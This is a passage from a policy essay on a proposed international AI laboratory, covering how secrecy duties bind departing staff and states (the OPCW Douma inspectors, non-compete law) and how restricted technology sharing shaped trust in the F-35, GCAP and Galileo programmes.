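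If the investigators find a breach, the laboratory can censure her and refuse to employ her again. Some organisations can also reduce benefits. The EU, for example, can temporarily withhold part of a retired official's pension, as long as it leaves enough to live on. But an engineer who worked at the laboratory for three years would have little pension to lose.

A criminal case may first require a waiver of immunity. National courts can't try international officials for what they said or did in their official work, even after they leave the job, because governments could otherwise punish them for unwelcome findings. The UN Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity if it would obstruct justice and the waiver wouldn't harm the UN. The head of the OPCW may waive immunity for serious breaches of confidentiality. Secretly passing files to a government is unlikely to count as official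 work, so a prosecutor might not need a waiver, but the laboratory could avoid a dispute over this by granting one.

A state must then be willing to prosecute and have a law that covers the offence. Prosecution can work well if the suspect and the evidence are in the same country. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. The law is less certain for international staff. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, which drew up the organisation's rules, wanted "credible and reliable sanctions" for serious breaches, but left national jurisdiction and compensation to possible later agreements with individual states.

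The engineer can challenge the laboratory's decision before an administrative tribunal. Dozens of organisations, including the IAEA and the OPCW, use the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Geneva. The tribunal normally requires proof of misconduct beyond reasonable doubt, and it also checks whether the information was secret. Union Syndicale's *EPO* summarises a 2018 case about a European Patent Office employee who had forwarded a letter to his union. The tribunal ruled that a letter isn't confidential merely because its sender says so.

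The tribunal hears complaints from staff against organisations, not the other way round. A former engineer could ask it to overturn her punishment, but the laboratory couldn't ask it to make her return a file.

### If her government has left

Most of these steps fail if the engineer lives in a state that has left the regime and wanted the method. Her government won't prosecute her for helping it. France and China, among others, generally don't extradite their own citizens, and a state that does could refuse in her case. The state's duty to prosecute under Article 194 would also have ended with its membership.

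Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, wrote to former colleagues in the Netherlands after he left to ask for more technical details. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he hadn't been properly summoned. By then Khan was running Pakistan's enrichment programme, and the case did not affect his work.

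The OPCW has a commission for disputes about confidentiality. The commission's rules are part of the policy discussed in the OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019). The commission deals with breaches that involve both the organisation and a member state, so it offers little help against a government that has left and won't cooperate.

A departing state can agree to keep enforcing secrecy, as Britain did in its 2019 withdrawal agreement with the EU. Article 339 still applies in Britain to information obtained before the end of the transition period, and the British government must make sure that people there obey it. Britain wanted continued trade with the EU and had secrets of its own in Brussels, so both sides gained. A state that left an AI regime on good terms might accept a similar clause, while one that left to build a rival model probably wouldn't.

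### The Douma inspectors

The OPCW's best-known confidentiality case shows how difficult enforcement can be even when no member state has left. In April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds in March 2019 to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team attributed the attack to a Syrian air force helicopter. Two inspectors, the engineer Ian Henderson and the chemist Brendan Whelan, disputed how the Fact-Finding Mission had reached its conclusion.

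Henderson wasn't a member of the mission but had helped it in Syria. According to the OPCW's inquiry, the mission's leader told him in July 2018 to stop contacting outsiders about a study of two gas cylinders found in Douma. The next month he recruited university professors to help him anyway and told them the work was official. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. Investigators later found documents and images on it from the OPCW's most sensitive category, "Highly Protected". He also exchanged drafts with the professors through his personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

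In the assessment, Henderson argued that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand. That would suggest rebels had staged the attack, since only the government side had aircraft. In May 2019 the assessment appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed official accounts of chemical attacks in Syria.

Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft report, left the OPCW in August 2018. The inquiry found that he then discussed Highly Protected information with OPCW staff, some of whom had no need to know it.

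The investigators interviewed 29 people between July 2019 and February 2020 and concluded that both men had committed deliberate and serious breaches. But they didn't have enough evidence to say that either man had given the assessment to the website. Henderson declined to take part and ignored an invitation to comment on the draft report. Whelan set conditions that the OPCW said its procedures didn't allow. The OPCW censured both, and Whelan (2026) says it barred him for life from working there again. It also introduced compulsory confidentiality training, with a yearly declaration from every employee.

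*OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) notes that Henderson denied leaking the document to the website, but he had told OPCW officials that he was happy to see it published. In a statement summarised in a United Nations document (2020), he said he wasn't a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard. He wanted scientists and engineers to settle the dispute.

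Whelan says he was trying to report scientific misconduct. German toxicologists had told the mission that chlorine didn't explain the deaths of more than 40 victims, and the final report left this out. Whelan wrote to the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, in March and April 2019. Arias replied in June, reminding him of his secrecy agreement. Whelan later learned from the tribunal papers that Arias had told staff not to engage with him.

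Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is very critical of Whelan, gives the other side. The OPCW says he approved the published interim report in writing, and the final report dealt with most of the supposedly suppressed material in his draft. In October 2019 he presented his evidence to a sympathetic panel in Brussels under the name "Alex", and WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents the following month. The inquiry's report doesn't mention the Brussels meeting, although presenting evidence there looks like a clearer breach than talking to former colleagues.

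Whelan took his case to the tribunal in Geneva and asked for €350,000. In late 2025 the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs, according to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*. The OPCW had never properly told him the charges. L'AntiDiplomatico's *Douma. L'OPCW condannata per diffamazione*, which is sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the OPCW had also withheld the full investigation report from him and changed its accusations during the case, dropping the claim about the website and instead accusing him of spreading his concerns inside the organisation. Mate's *‘Highly Protected’* adds that the OPCW objected to Whelan's letters to Arias because they contained Highly Protected information.

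The tribunal didn't decide what had happened in Douma, and its ruling on procedure doesn't show that Whelan had kept every secret he was supposed to. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* said in 2020 that both men might face legal action, but no prosecution seems to have followed. The OPCW therefore lost a case it had defended for about six years, over a penalty that mostly prevented a former employee from returning.

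### Chickens, secrets and skill

Even a perfectly enforced secrecy agreement would cover only part of what a researcher takes home. The English case *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986) illustrates the limit. Fowler had set up his employer's business of selling fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He left and started a competing business, and several colleagues joined him. The company complained that they were using what they knew about its customers, routes and prices, but their contracts didn't forbid them to compete.

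The Court of Appeal ruled for Fowler. While people work for a company, they must not misuse its confidential information. After they leave, the duty implied in their contract protects only trade secrets and information that is nearly as sensitive. To decide what is protected, a court considers the job, the nature of the information, whether the employer had stressed that it was secret, and whether the employee could easily separate it from other knowledge she is free to use. The sales information was not protected because the staff needed it for their daily work and knew it from memory.

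By this test, the exact data mixture for a frontier model would be a trade secret, and the ability to recognise a failing training run from its graphs would be skill. Knowledge that a promising idea doesn't work at large scale is harder to classify, because an engineer can avoid describing the failed experiment to her new colleagues but can hardly be expected to repeat it.

A former staff member can swear not to reveal a setting used at the joint laboratory, but she can't keep an oath not to use the judgement she gained there, because she uses it in every technical decision. Nobody could check whether she had kept such an oath, since a good choice at her new job could come from the laboratory, a published paper or her own experiments.

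The judges in *Faccenda* left open whether the law should be stricter with a former employee who sells information than with one who uses it to earn a living. That could matter for a scientist who returns to her home country. If she works there as an engineer, she is using her skill, but writing her ministry a report on the laboratory's methods is much closer to selling its secrets.

Some American courts have dealt with the overlap by temporarily barring people from a new job. In *PepsiCo v Redmond* (1995), an appeals court upheld an order that kept a Pepsi manager from starting work at a rival for about five months, finding that he would inevitably use Pepsi's plans for that year. California's courts reject this reasoning.

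### What AI companies can forbid

A non-compete clause bans staff from working for competitors for a time, which avoids the problem of separating secrets from skill. Whether an AI company can use one depends mostly on where its staff work. California doesn't enforce non-competes against ordinary employees, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't use them for researchers there. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the ban and the commission gave up in 2025.

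Google DeepMind uses noncompete clauses in Britain. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some staff who worked on Google's Gemini models had to wait six months before joining a competitor, and some senior researchers a year, on full pay. Mistral and DeepSeek haven't published their contracts, so the table gives the legal limits for those two companies.

| Company | Main location | Can it make a researcher wait? |
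|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | California | No |
| Google DeepMind | London | Yes, reportedly for 6–12 months with pay |
| Mistral | Paris | Only if the ban is necessary, paid, and limited in time and area |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | For up to two years with monthly pay, if the researcher is senior or has access to secrets |

Non-competes can also drive away good staff. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old competition law. Matt Marx and colleagues found that inventors there afterwards changed jobs about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states. But a later study found that Michigan's inventors, especially the best ones, became more likely to move to states that didn't enforce non-competes. A joint laboratory with a strict non-compete might lose applicants to companies in California.

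### Better terms for an AI body

A joint laboratory could start by telling departing staff exactly what they must keep secret. At her exit interview, an engineer would sign a list of particular datasets, settings and unpublished results, and she would be free to use everything else. A court could enforce this list more easily than a general promise of discretion. The list would be valuable to a spy, so the signed copy should stay at the laboratory.

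Seconded staff need special rules because they still work for their governments. National officials seconded to the European Commission, for example, must keep its secrets after they return home, but their own administrations still employ them, and the Commission's main sanction is to end the secondment. An AI laboratory could require each state to make breaches a crime before sending staff. The founding treaty could copy Article 194's duty to prosecute and make it continue after a state withdraws, as Britain's duty under Article 339 did. Even if one government ignored the duty, a later one could still enforce the law.

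The laboratory could also pay departing staff to stay out of frontier research for a time. EU officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid a job that is related to their last three years of work and conflicts with its interests. Suppose 200 researchers leave a joint laboratory when their government does, and the laboratory pays each of them at a rate of $300,000 a year to stay out of frontier research for six months. That would cost $30 million, less than 3% of a $1.1 billion training run. At recent rates, public models would close most of the laboratory's lead in that time. The laboratory could pay monthly and stop if someone broke the agreement, so it wouldn't need a foreign court to enforce it.

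Nobody outside would notice if a researcher on paid leave advised her ministry in private. But the payments would help people who didn't want to join a national project straight away, because they could cite their contract as a reason to refuse and wouldn't need a salary.

Long secrecy duties also make it harder to report wrongdoing, so the laboratory would need to protect whistleblowers. Frits Veerman, a photographer at the Dutch firm where Khan worked, warned his managers in the 1970s that Khan might be a spy. He lost his job in 1978. More than 40 years later, a Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that he had suffered for reporting his suspicions.

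The UN protects staff who report outside the organisation only if the matter is serious, such as a significant threat to public safety, and the usual internal channels are unsafe or have failed. Staff can meet the second condition, for example, by reporting internally and hearing nothing about the result for six months. That could be longer than the interval between two frontier models, so an AI safety researcher would need an answer within weeks.

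The laboratory could appoint an independent inspector with clearance to read everything, and state in its rules that a report to the inspector is never a breach. Whelan's letters to Arias would then have been lawful whatever they contained. If the inspector didn't answer in time, the researcher could go to a small panel of cleared judges and scientists.

Member governments shouldn't sit on that panel, because they may have their own reasons to discredit a finding. In April 2019 Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, sent the OPCW a letter whose points about the cylinders were very similar to Henderson's, according to Al-Bab. His assessment didn't become public until the following month.

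## Effects of restricted sharing on trust among members

A secrecy agreement binds every scientist at a joint laboratory, although most of them will never pass a secret to a former member. Other restrictions on sharing similarly limit what loyal members receive because another member might leave. The loyal members may resent this enough to leave themselves or build a rival.

Governments seldom admit to holding something back from allies because the alliance might end. Donald Trump did so in March 2025, when he announced a new American fighter, the F-47. He said the United States would probably tone down the version it sold to allies by about 10%, because "someday, maybe they're not our allies".

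### When a restriction backfires

A restriction discourages a member from leaving only if it reduces the value of leaving by more than it reduces the value of staying. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a state, and the state could get 7 a year outside by using what it had kept, so it would lose 3 a year by leaving. Stricter rules on weights might reduce the value of leaving to 5 and the value of membership to 9, so the state would lose 4. But if the same rules reduced the value of membership to 7, the state would lose only 2 and would be more likely to leave than before the rules were tightened.

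The total loss from the rules is also greater in a larger regime. If each of nine members loses 1 unit a year, they lose 9 in total. If a departure without the rules would make the others lose 40 units and has a 10% chance of happening each year, their expected loss is 4 units a year, less than half of what they lose under the rules.

These sums leave out trust, which is hard to measure. Governments' statements, votes, contracts and payments are on record, but whether a government trusted its partners less after sharing was restricted usually has to be inferred, since it often had other reasons for what it did.

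### The F-35's source code

Eight allies paid to help the United States develop the F-35. Britain, the only top-tier partner, contributed about $2 billion. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million for the second tier, and Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark paid between $110 million and $195 million each. Partners in higher tiers had more influence over the design, but no tier included the source code, which engineers need to change the aircraft's software themselves.

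In March 2006 Britain's procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told US senators that Britain couldn't buy the F-35 without the technology to operate it independently. In May, George W. Bush and Tony Blair agreed that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its F-35s, and Britain signed the production agreement that December. In 2009 an official from the American programme office told Reuters that no partner would get the aircraft's source code, but Britain stayed in the programme and kept buying F-35s.

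By threatening to leave, Britain therefore obtained a promise but not the code. Several other partners found a partial solution and now update their aircraft's data on enemy radars at shared laboratories on an American air base in Florida. Israel, which wasn't one of the eight partners, negotiated the right to add some of its own electronics, so access depended on a state's bargaining power as well as its tier.

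The F-35's source code became an issue again in March 2025, after the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. European politicians asked whether the Americans could also disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch, but partners without the source code couldn't fully check this. Portugal's defence minister said doubts about American predictability were a reason to reconsider buying the aircraft, and Canada reviewed its order. Trump was also threatening allies with tariffs and talking about annexing Canada, so neither reaction shows that the missing code had destroyed trust.

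### What Turkey's industry kept

Turkey is the only partner that the United States has removed from the F-35 programme. It had planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 parts, including centre fuselages and cockpit displays. In July 2019 Turkey began receiving the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and American officials feared Russia would use the system to learn how to detect the F-35. The White House announced Turkey's removal five days after the first delivery.

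Turkey lost its aircraft, its pilots' training places and future work that the Pentagon valued at more than $9 billion. Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion. The US Air Force later bought eight of the jets that Turkey had ordered.

Turkish companies kept their factories and the staff who had learned to make parts for the F-35 stealth fighter to American standards. One of them, Turkish Aerospace Industries, is building Turkey's own fighter, KAAN, which first flew in February 2024. The F-35 work probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Turkey had begun planning KAAN around 2010 and had assembled American F-16s since the 1980s. The KAAN prototype uses American engines, so the United States still has some control over the project.

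Removing Turkey from the F-35 program was costly for the other partners too. The Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million moving the work elsewhere, and it kept accepting Turkish parts under existing contracts until 2022. An AI regime would have similar trouble cutting off the Netherlands or Germany while its chip suppliers needed equipment from them.

Turkey says it bought Russia's S-400 air defence system because the United States wouldn't sell it Patriot missiles on acceptable terms, including access to the technology and a share of production. American officials say they made several offers. If Turkey is right, the refusal to share Patriot technology helped to end its cooperation with the United States on the F-35 fighter, because Washington removed it from that programme over the S-400 purchase. But President Erdoğan also had political reasons to move closer to Russia, especially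 after the failed coup of 2016.

### Equal partners in a new fighter

Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 to build a fighter by 2035. As Marrone (2025) explains in *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK*, a leading company from each country owns a third of the joint venture. The partners also agreed on "freedom of action" and "freedom of modification", which let each use and change the aircraft as it sees fit. Tony Osborne of *Aviation Week* described the same principles to a UK parliamentary committee.

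Japan provides the strongest evidence that these terms were a response to American restrictions. In the 1980s the United States pressed Japan to develop its F-2 fighter jointly, based on the F-16, but didn't share critical technology such as flight control. Japan developed much of the aircraft itself at great expense. It later bought F-35s that it hadn't helped develop, so it has no access to the technology and must pay for frequent updates. In 2018 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, offered Japan a hybrid of the F-22 and F-35 but didn't guarantee that it would disclose the core F-35 technology. Japan rejected the offer and made freedom of modification a condition for its next fighter. Rules on classified information reportedly hampered Lockheed's later work on the Japanese project, before Britain's BAE Systems in effect replaced it (Breaking Defense, 2022).

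Italian officials and companies also complained that the F-35 contained "black boxes" whose workings they weren't allowed to see. But all three countries had other motives. They wanted to share the cost, Britain wanted to save its combat aircraft industry, and the American successor to the F-22 was secret and on a different timetable. The United States publicly supported Japan's decision, and the three countries still fly F-35s.

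These countries stayed in the F-35 program, but American restrictions seem to have affected the terms on which they joined their next project, GCAP, two decades after the F-35 agreements. Members of an AI regime would face the same choice much sooner, because each new generation of models would give them a reason to reconsider.

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing the GCAP fighter jet on equal terms, but they have still quarrelled over sharing technology. Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, told Reuters in April 2025 that Britain was more reluctant to share it than its partners were. The partners also depend on each other's money. Kington's *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (2026) reports that the British government provided essential funding on the day the project's cash was due to run out. Two days later the partners awarded a £4.6 billion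 contract, according to Kington's *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (2026). 24tv.ua's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения* reports that this money will last only until the end of 2027.

The partners leave some decisions to each country, which gives them fewer things to dispute. For example, each will choose its own uncrewed aircraft to fly beside the fighter, according to UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm participation in new fighter programme*. Members of a joint AI laboratory could similarly share a general model and fine-tune it separately for military or intelligence work.

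Equality among the founders can also make it harder for others to join. A new member of GCAP needs unanimous approval, and Marrone expected any newcomer to be a junior partner. When Germany showed interest in 2026, Italy offered it observer status with no role in the design. Mediafax's *Italia se opune planurilor Germaniei de a participa la dezvoltarea unui avion*, relaying a *Financial Times* report, quotes a German official who called this "unacceptable". Italy and Japan feared delays and losing contracts to German companies. Germany was also considering alternatives with Spain and the Swedish company Saab.

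Germany needed a new partner because its joint fighter project with France had collapsed that June. In 2021 Éric Trappier, the head of the French manufacturer Dassault, told French senators that he didn't want to hand over his company's existing know-how. He asked how Dassault would be protected from competitors if the programme was cancelled two years later. He had good reason to worry about a partner leaving with Dassault's knowledge, but his reluctance also made it harder to work together. The companies also disagreed about leadership and the division of work, so the dispute over know-how can't explain the collapse by itself.

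### Britain and Galileo

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its open signal, but only authorised government users can use its encrypted service, which is harder to jam or fake. Britain said it had paid about £1.2 billion into the programme. Surrey Satellite Technology, a British company, built the navigation payloads for 34 satellites, and other British companies worked on ground control and encryption.

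The EU began to protect itself before Britain left. In 2017 the *Financial Times* reported that new contract terms let the EU cancel without penalty if a supplier was no longer based in a member state. In January 2018 the EU decided to move a backup security centre from England to Spain. That year the European Commission refused to share sensitive information about the encrypted service, because Britain would still have it after leaving.

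Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, said that Britain could still use Galileo's encrypted signal under a suitable agreement. But British companies couldn't make the security modules, under rules that Britain had approved as a member in 2011. Britain considered access inadequate for its armed forces without a role in the design. In a May 2018 paper, the British government called Galileo a test case for future security cooperation and warned that excluding British industry could bring the EU up to €1 billion in extra costs and three years of delay. The European Space Agency's member states voted the next month to go ahead with new contracts, although Britain had asked them to wait.

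Britain then threatened to build a rival to Galileo and set aside £92 million to plan it. Ministers expected the system to cost £3–5 billion. In late 2018 Theresa May gave up on military use of Galileo and said that the armed forces couldn't depend on a system Britain couldn't be sure of. In July 2020 the government agreed to put $500 million into OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company whose satellites provide internet access and weren't designed for navigation. It ended the plan for a full navigation system that September.

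Surrey Satellite Technology kept its engineers and their experience of building the payloads, but no longer had Galileo contracts to use it on. The British government still had access to the encrypted American GPS signal, so it could manage without building a rival to Galileo. British voters had chosen to leave the EU in 2016 for other reasons, so the restrictions didn't cause Britain's departure. May's statement shows that she didn't want to rely on the EU's system, but not how far the dispute damaged trust on other matters.

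Galileo had itself begun partly as a response to US restrictions on GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and its armed forces still controlled the system afterwards. In 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe risked becoming an American vassal without its own system. The EU approved Galileo in 2002 and started its first services in 2016.

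China joined Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation project, in 2003 and promised €200 million, but the EU excluded it from the encrypted service. Chinese engineers worked with European companies on some projects. China then expanded its own system, BeiDou, and in 2007 launched the first satellite of a new series, which used frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted signal. China had already launched experimental BeiDou satellites in 2000, so the exclusion probably accelerated the project but can't have started it.

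### The argument for unequal access

Galileo and BeiDou suggest that large powers can respond to restrictions by building their own systems, though these are famous cases, chosen because someone built a rival. Many states accept less than equal access because the alternative is no access. Belfield defends a US-led project on these grounds and uses the F-35 as his model. The United States might refuse to share anything if it had to share everything, and an ally with limited access still gets more than it could develop alone.

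Belfield thinks allies would also have some protection against bad terms, because they could negotiate before joining, complain afterwards and leave if necessary. They have chip factories, researchers and cheap electricity that the United States wants, and could use them for a joint project of their own. He lists Airbus, Galileo and Europe's Ariane rockets as models for such a project, but calls it second best because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

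Clear limits on sharing can also let states cooperate when they don't fully trust each other, as in Urenco's sales of sealed centrifuges. But Britain's quarrel with the EU over Galileo shows that agreeing on limits early isn't always enough, because a government may accept a rule for outsiders without expecting to become an outsider itself.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biggest example of unequal rules, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other parties. Dennis and colleagues describe this inequality as increasingly contentious, and in 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans the weapons for everyone. Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the older treaty. Most states evidently preferred to accept rules they resented rather than risk their neighbours building bombs too.

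### Binding the United States too

In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill gives the United States a majority of the votes but wants encrypted weights and kill switches to restrain it as well as the other members. A small member that left with a copy of the weights might catch up with the others for a while, but the United States could take over half the laboratory's computers and perhaps dominate the rest of the world. Safeguards that applied only to small members would therefore not cover a US departure, which would be the most dangerous one.

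MacAskill also thinks sharing power could help the United States. Foreign researchers might hesitate to help build AGI if it would leave one country dominant, and the best American researchers might accept strict security more willingly in an international project. Other states could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the United States refused to share power, though he admits such threats seem far-fetched now. He argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

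The history of Intelsat, his model, gives him some support. The American company Comsat held about 61% of the organisation when it began in 1964, under terms meant to be temporary. The members fixed the unfair voting system from within, through new agreements that came into force in 1973 and limited any member to 40% of the votes. But the United States had meanwhile agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners didn't use it commercially in competition with Intelsat. That restriction on a related technology helped persuade European members to develop a rival rocket, Ariane.

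The terms in MacAskill's draft are also temporary. Members would agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Smaller members might accept unequal terms more easily if they expected better ones later. However, the United States would need their chips and researchers less once AGI existed, so smaller members would do better to secure the important safeguards at the start.

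### Which devices can members trust?

The devices differ in who bears the burden, and in whether a member can tell that the laboratory is applying them fairly.

| Device | Who bears most of the burden | Is it equal? | Can a member check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed transfer | Members that want to run the newest model themselves | Only if the host state waits too | Yes for declared models, no for secret ones |
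| Compartmentalisation | Visiting scientists and states excluded from a team | Rarely | Hardly, because access lists are secret |
| Weight custody | Researchers who need the weights, and the host state | Key shares can be equal, but only the host has the machines | Partly, by inspecting the machines and software |
| Hosted access | Members without a data centre | No | Partly, by testing the service |
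| Duties on states | States with their own AI companies | On paper | Yes, if inspectors can visit every member |
| Duties on staff | Individual scientists | Yes, if everyone signs the same terms | Partly, through published rulings |

Delayed transfer is probably the easiest restriction to apply fairly. When the laboratory finishes a model, it can publish a hash of the weights. Members that receive the file months later can check it against that hash to confirm that nobody has replaced it with a weaker version. They also need assurance that the host state's agencies haven't received the weights early. Other members would find a delay that exempted the United States much harder to accept than a longer one that applied to everyone.

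Members that use a hosted model depend on the host even if it treats them equally, but they can test for unequal treatment. Two states could each send the model 1,000 questions and compare their scores. If the model answers about 70% correctly, chance alone would usually produce a difference of less than 4 percentage points. If one state scored 63% and the other 70% with the same settings, the first would have good evidence that it was getting a weaker model. This comparison would not detect a host that gave all foreign members the same weaker model, so an inspector would also have to run the test from the host government's accounts.

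Compartmentalisation is the form of restricted sharing most likely to cause suspicion. A scientist who is refused a document can't tell whether she didn't need it or the laboratory distrusts her country, and explaining the refusal might reveal the secret. The laboratory could publish the percentage of requests it refuses, by nationality, without describing the documents. If it refused 40% of requests from Japanese scientists and 10% of those from Americans, Japan could ask a cleared inspector to find out why. Compartmentalisation also harms members by hindering the work itself.

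Joint custody of model weights can constrain the host state more than the other measures can, but requiring many approvals can cause deadlock. Member states' technicians can inspect the building and the software, but their governments must still trust the mostly American companies that make the chips. Legal duties can be worded the same for every member, but applying them equally is harder. For example, a ban on using joint methods after leaving burdens a state with AI companies far more than one without any.

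If the founders can't restrict all members equally, they could compensate those that are restricted more. A state excluded from the most sensitive team might pay lower dues or get more computing time for its universities. The F-35 programme did something similar when it charged partners in lower tiers less and gave them less influence. Money wouldn't reassure a government that feared a military threat from the host, so the founders should first try to equalise the restrictions on military use.
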